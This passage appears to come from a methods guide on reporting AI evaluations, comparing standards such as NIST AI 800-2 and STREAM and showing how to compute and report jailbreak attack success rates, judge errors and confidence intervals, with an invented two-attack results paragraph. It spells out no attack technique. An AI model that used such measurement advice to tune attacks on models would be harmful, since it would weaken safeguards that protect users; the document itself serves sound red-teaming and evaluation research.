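Xun's study of a small language model used a log of this kind. Xun reports recording each experiment's thresholds, test sets and analyses in the log before its data existed, along with the wording of the claims that would follow from each possible outcome. One criterion required an error measure to fall to 0.08 or less. The result was 0.38, and Xun reported the failure.

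The log stored a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing the file almost always changes its hash, so a reader can check that a published plan matches the hash in the log. The hash alone doesn't show when the plan was written, since someone can compute one after seeing the results. To establish the date, the researcher has to publish the hash when the plan is written or have an independent service record the date. Xun used MD5, an old method that lets people deliberately construct two different files with the same hash. A newer method such as SHA-256 avoids that weakness.

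A log with a trustworthy date proves only that a particular plan existed by then. The researchers may already have run the experiment, may not have followed the plan, or may have registered ten plans and revealed only the one that worked. Publishing a list of all registrations helps readers spot unreported plans. Dated records of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, help them check when the experiment was run and whether it followed the plan, though they still have to trust that those records are complete.

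## What do existing reporting standards require, and what do they leave out?

Most reporting standards for AI evaluations require some measure of uncertainty but leave the choice of method to the evaluator. They generally set no minimum number of prompts, and those that cover model judges call for a check against human labels rather than a rate corrected for the judge's errors. Nearly all are voluntary, and most cover capability tests rather than attacks.

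### Five standards compared

In January 2026 NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. The final version had probably not appeared by July, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still cited the draft that month in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That document is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States.

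The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a blog post for all kinds of evaluators, from developers to academics. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is narrower and lists what AI developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents they publish alongside new models. Each criterion has a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit.

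The NeurIPS conference requires authors to submit a completed checklist with their paper. In the 2025 edition, authors had to state whether they reported error bars, how they had calculated them and which sources of variation the bars captured. Authors could answer "no" if they gave a reason, so the checklist did not require them to report error bars.

| Standard | Status | Intervals | Sample size | Judge validation | Pre-specified outcomes | Released data |
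|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Voluntary | Confidence intervals | Trials per item weighed against cost | No method for correcting judge scores | Define objectives first | Consider item-level results |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Voluntary | Interpretation of results is out of scope | Power analysis, weighed against cost | Compare with human judgements on a representative sample | State beforehand what the test is for | Document changes to the protocol |
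| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Voluntary | On almost all evaluations, no method named | No minimum | Disclose how far people checked the judge | State the purpose | Open by default, with exceptions for safety |
| NeurIPS checklist, 2025 | Compulsory form | Error bars, with their source and method | No minimum | No item | No item | Data and code encouraged |
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Voluntary | Interval or standard error | State the number of items | State whether anyone validated the judge | State whether thresholds came before the results | One example question and answer |

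An attack paper could meet most of these requirements and still omit how many tries each prompt received, which prompts shared a seed, or whether the judge made different errors on different attacks. STREAM and the international network's document both exclude red-teaming. The Canadian institute comes closest to covering the counting rule, because it asks evaluators to make clear whether a result describes a single trial or a user who asks the same question in hundreds of ways.

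STREAM also has a loophole that lets developers get full credit without validating a model judge, as long as they briefly explain why. To get full credit, developers who did validate the judge must report how well it agreed with people or with another judge. Even that agreement score may not be enough to correct a success rate for the judge's errors.

### Intervals without a method

Arawjo complains that NIST and the Canadian institute ask for confidence intervals without recommending methods for small samples or model judges. This gap matters for attack papers because a paper whose attack fails on all 50 prompts can report a normal-approximation interval of 0% to 0%, state its confidence level, and still meet STREAM's minimum for uncertainty.

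The Canadian institute gives an example in which a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the 95% interval is 74% to 89%. Those limits match the Wilson interval, while the normal approximation would give 76% to 90%. But the post doesn't name the method, so a reader who follows the advice could easily use the wrong formula.

The post also wrongly describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from repeating the evaluation with similar questions. The score on a second test of the same size would fall inside the first interval only about 83% of the time.

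The post then compares scores of 83 and 87 and suggests that, because their intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer the second model. That conclusion is right for those scores, because even the pairing of results most favourable to the second model gives p = 0.125 on McNemar's test. But overlap alone doesn't justify it, because scores of 83 and 91 also have overlapping intervals, and the same kind of pairing gives p = 0.008.

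STREAM's sample text shows why naming the method isn't enough either. It reports an invented model's score as 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5% from ten runs of the full benchmark. A neighbouring example gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which over ten runs would produce a margin of 5.1 points, almost the same as the one reported. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between runs. An interval that also covered variation across similar questions would be wider, and readers could not compute it from the text.

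McCaslin and colleagues have a reason for leaving the choice open. STREAM is a standard for reporting, not for the quality of the evaluation, and they expect to revise it as the science develops. A fixed method can also be a bad one. Arawjo notes that a set of software-engineering guidelines suggests bootstrap-based comparisons, which are often unreliable in small samples. (NIST's separate document, AI 800-3, does propose a method, the mixed model, but it isn't a reporting standard.)

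A standard could reasonably recommend a default interval, such as the Wilson interval for a single rate from independent prompts, and allow others if the paper names them. It should also require the counts and a statement of what the interval covers.

### Accuracy and reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a different criticism, that average accuracy doesn't show whether an AI agent behaves the same way each time. One agent may always fail on the same tasks, while another with the same accuracy fails on different tasks in every run. Developers can study and fix the first agent's failures much more easily. Consistency also matters for attacks, because retrying helps an attacker only on prompts where the outcome varies between tries.

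The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call the findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. Faulty answer keys also distorted the measure of how well agents predict their own success. Nearly all the agents appeared better at this after the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark.

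The NIST draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They are right that a single run can't measure consistency. But a paper that only estimates how often an attack works on new prompts may not need repeated runs, because testing more prompts usually reduces the uncertainty faster. The requirement should depend on the claim, and any paper that calls a model or defence "reliable" should have to report repeated runs.

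Five runs are also too few to classify individual prompts. If an attack succeeds on a prompt 90% of the time, all five runs will succeed 59% of the time, so the prompt will often look like one where the attack never fails. Averages over many prompts are more informative.

### How well do papers and model reports comply?

The survey of 445 benchmark papers found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on developers' model reports. It applies STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

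Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and another 8 were partly met at best. No report met the remaining 7. Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, so they make any single report look better than it was. The table gives the number of criteria that each report met at least partly for its best-documented benchmark:

| Model report | Criteria met at least partly | Applicable criteria |
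|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Reed and colleagues give figures in their text for two benchmarks, and the o3 row covers one of them. On the other benchmark, the o3 report met 8 of 22 applicable criteria.

All three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, but they reported the results differently. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human scores that the other two included. None of the three specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions, which is the STREAM criterion closest to a pre-specified outcome.

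Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older model o1 both scored 59% on a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version that requires selecting every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The scores may have been equal in the first version only because it was too easy to separate the two models.

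These figures describe practice before STREAM existed, so they can't show whether developers followed it. They are also old for this field. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, which suggests the average report disclosed less. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, and two of them usually scored each benchmark separately before the group settled disagreements. They invited the companies to object, but acknowledge that other readers could reasonably score some criteria differently.

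Some companies with low scores may have run the right analysis but left it out of their reports to protect sensitive information or because time was short. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists how to communicate uncertainty, how to validate model judges and what reports should contain among its open research questions. Developers therefore have no agreed method to follow, but they could already publish counts, numbers of runs and human checks of their judges.

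### What human labels and repeated runs cost

In one of STREAM's invented examples, expert graders spend an average of eight minutes on each question. At that speed, two people who each label the same 100 outputs would need about 27 hours in total. If experts cost $200 an hour, the labels would cost about $5,300.

How much human labels add to a study's relative cost depends on what produces the outputs. If each output is one chatbot reply, the labels may cost far more than everything else in the study. If each output comes from an agent attempt that costs $200, the labels cost the same as 27 extra attempts, so skipping them would save little.

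More runs can narrow the interval but can't correct the judge's errors, so it makes sense to collect enough labels to estimate those errors before adding runs.

Repeated agent runs are harder to justify when new tasks are available. Suppose a team can afford 200 runs, and the variances are the same as in the earlier example of 100 prompts (0.15 between tasks and 0.10 within them). The standard error for similar tasks depends on how the team divides the runs:

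| Design | Standard error | Evidence about consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 3.5 points | None |
| 100 tasks, two runs each | 4.5 points | How often outcomes change, on average |
| 40 tasks, five runs each | 6.5 points | A rough picture of individual tasks |

On a fixed budget, running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers did, nearly doubles the standard error compared with running five times as many tasks once each. Two runs per task are enough to estimate average consistency, because the expected share of tasks whose two runs have different outcomes is twice the average variance within tasks. That share is 20% here.

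A team can also run most tasks once and a random subset twice. With 160 tasks and 40 of them repeated, the standard error from the first runs alone is 4.0 points. If 8 of the 40 repeated tasks change outcome, the Wilson interval for the share that change is 11% to 35%, which is imprecise but much better than no evidence. If only 40 tasks exist, repeating them is the only way to use the remaining budget, and running each one five times reduces the standard error from 7.9 points to 6.5.

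### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph reports an invented study of two attacks. It assumes that the rest of the paper describes the attacks, the judge's instructions and the definition of a harmful reply.

"Our primary outcome, registered before the final run, is the difference between attacks A and B in the share of requests on which at least one of five tries produces a harmful reply. The claim concerns new requests of the kind in our collection, sent to version 2.1 of the target model. Specialists wrote the 2,000 requests in the collection without a language model. We drew 400 at random, with one wording each, and used none of them to develop either attack. Refusals count as failures, and no technical errors occurred.

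"The judge flagged 180 of the 400 requests for attack A (45%, 95% Wilson interval 40% to 50%) and 120 for attack B (30%, interval 26% to 35%). Two people then labelled both attacks' replies to the same 100 randomly chosen requests, without knowing which attack had produced each reply. They agreed on 188 of 200 verdicts, and a third person settled the rest. Against these labels, the judge's sensitivity was 36/40 for A and 21/24 for B, and its specificity was 54/60 for A and 67/76 for B.

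"Corrected with PPI++, the success rates are 42% for A (95% interval 35% to 49%) and 24% for B (17% to 31%). The corrected difference, paired by request, is 18 percentage points (10 to 25). These intervals account for uncertainty from selecting the requests, sampling the replies and selecting which requests humans labelled. They do not account for mistakes that both labellers made."

The corrected intervals are wider than the raw ones because they depend heavily on the 100 requests that people labelled. Each label applies to the verdict on a request, so the labellers had to read all five replies to it.

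### Data that others need to recompute the result

Readers can reconstruct both corrected success rates from the counts in that paragraph. For attack A, the judge flagged 42 of the 100 labelled requests (36 correctly and 6 wrongly), which leaves 138 flagged among the other 300. Readers can't reconstruct the interval for the difference, because it depends on whether the two attacks succeeded on the same requests and whether the judge erred on the same ones. Treating the two corrected rates as independent would give an interval of about 9 to 28 points instead of 10 to 25.

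The solution is to release a table with one row for every try. The invented study would have 4,000 rows, from 400 requests, two attacks and five tries. A second table would hold the human verdicts. Together they need the following information:

| Information | What it lets readers do |
|---|---|
| A code for each request, identical across attacks | Pair the results and recompute the difference |
| The request's source, author or generator, and any seed | Cluster related prompts |
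| Attack, model version and settings | Separate the conditions |
| Try number | Calculate success with fewer tries |
| Reply, refusal or technical error | Apply a different rule for exclusions |
| The judge's version and its label for each reply | Recompute the raw rates |
| Each person's verdict before any discussion | Estimate the judge's errors and human agreement |
| Which requests people labelled, and each one's chance of selection | Weight the human labels correctly |
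| Development or held-out set | Exclude prompts that the team used for tuning |

The analysis code should accompany the tables, since small choices such as the PPI++ weight can change the last digit of a result. According to Princeton University, the NIST draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting item-level results alongside averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts let other researchers relabel the replies, which they can't do from a table of outcomes.

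Attack researchers often have good reasons to withhold transcripts and prompts. The Canadian institute advises against publishing details that would help people misuse a model, and suggests sharing jailbreak methods securely with the developer or a government institute. It also recommends keeping part of a test set private so that developers don't train later models on it. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, divides information about biological tests into what companies should publish, share with trusted experts, or keep private.

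These concerns don't usually prevent researchers from releasing outcomes. Researchers can replace each request with a random code and describe its subject only broadly, so that the table contains neither the harmful text nor the attack. The codes should not be derived from the text, because someone could then test guesses about which requests the study used.

Outsiders can check the arithmetic from coded outcomes, but an independent reviewer needs the original requests and replies to check whether the requests were harmful and the human labels were right. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive details, in which the developer gives the details to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party in the model report.
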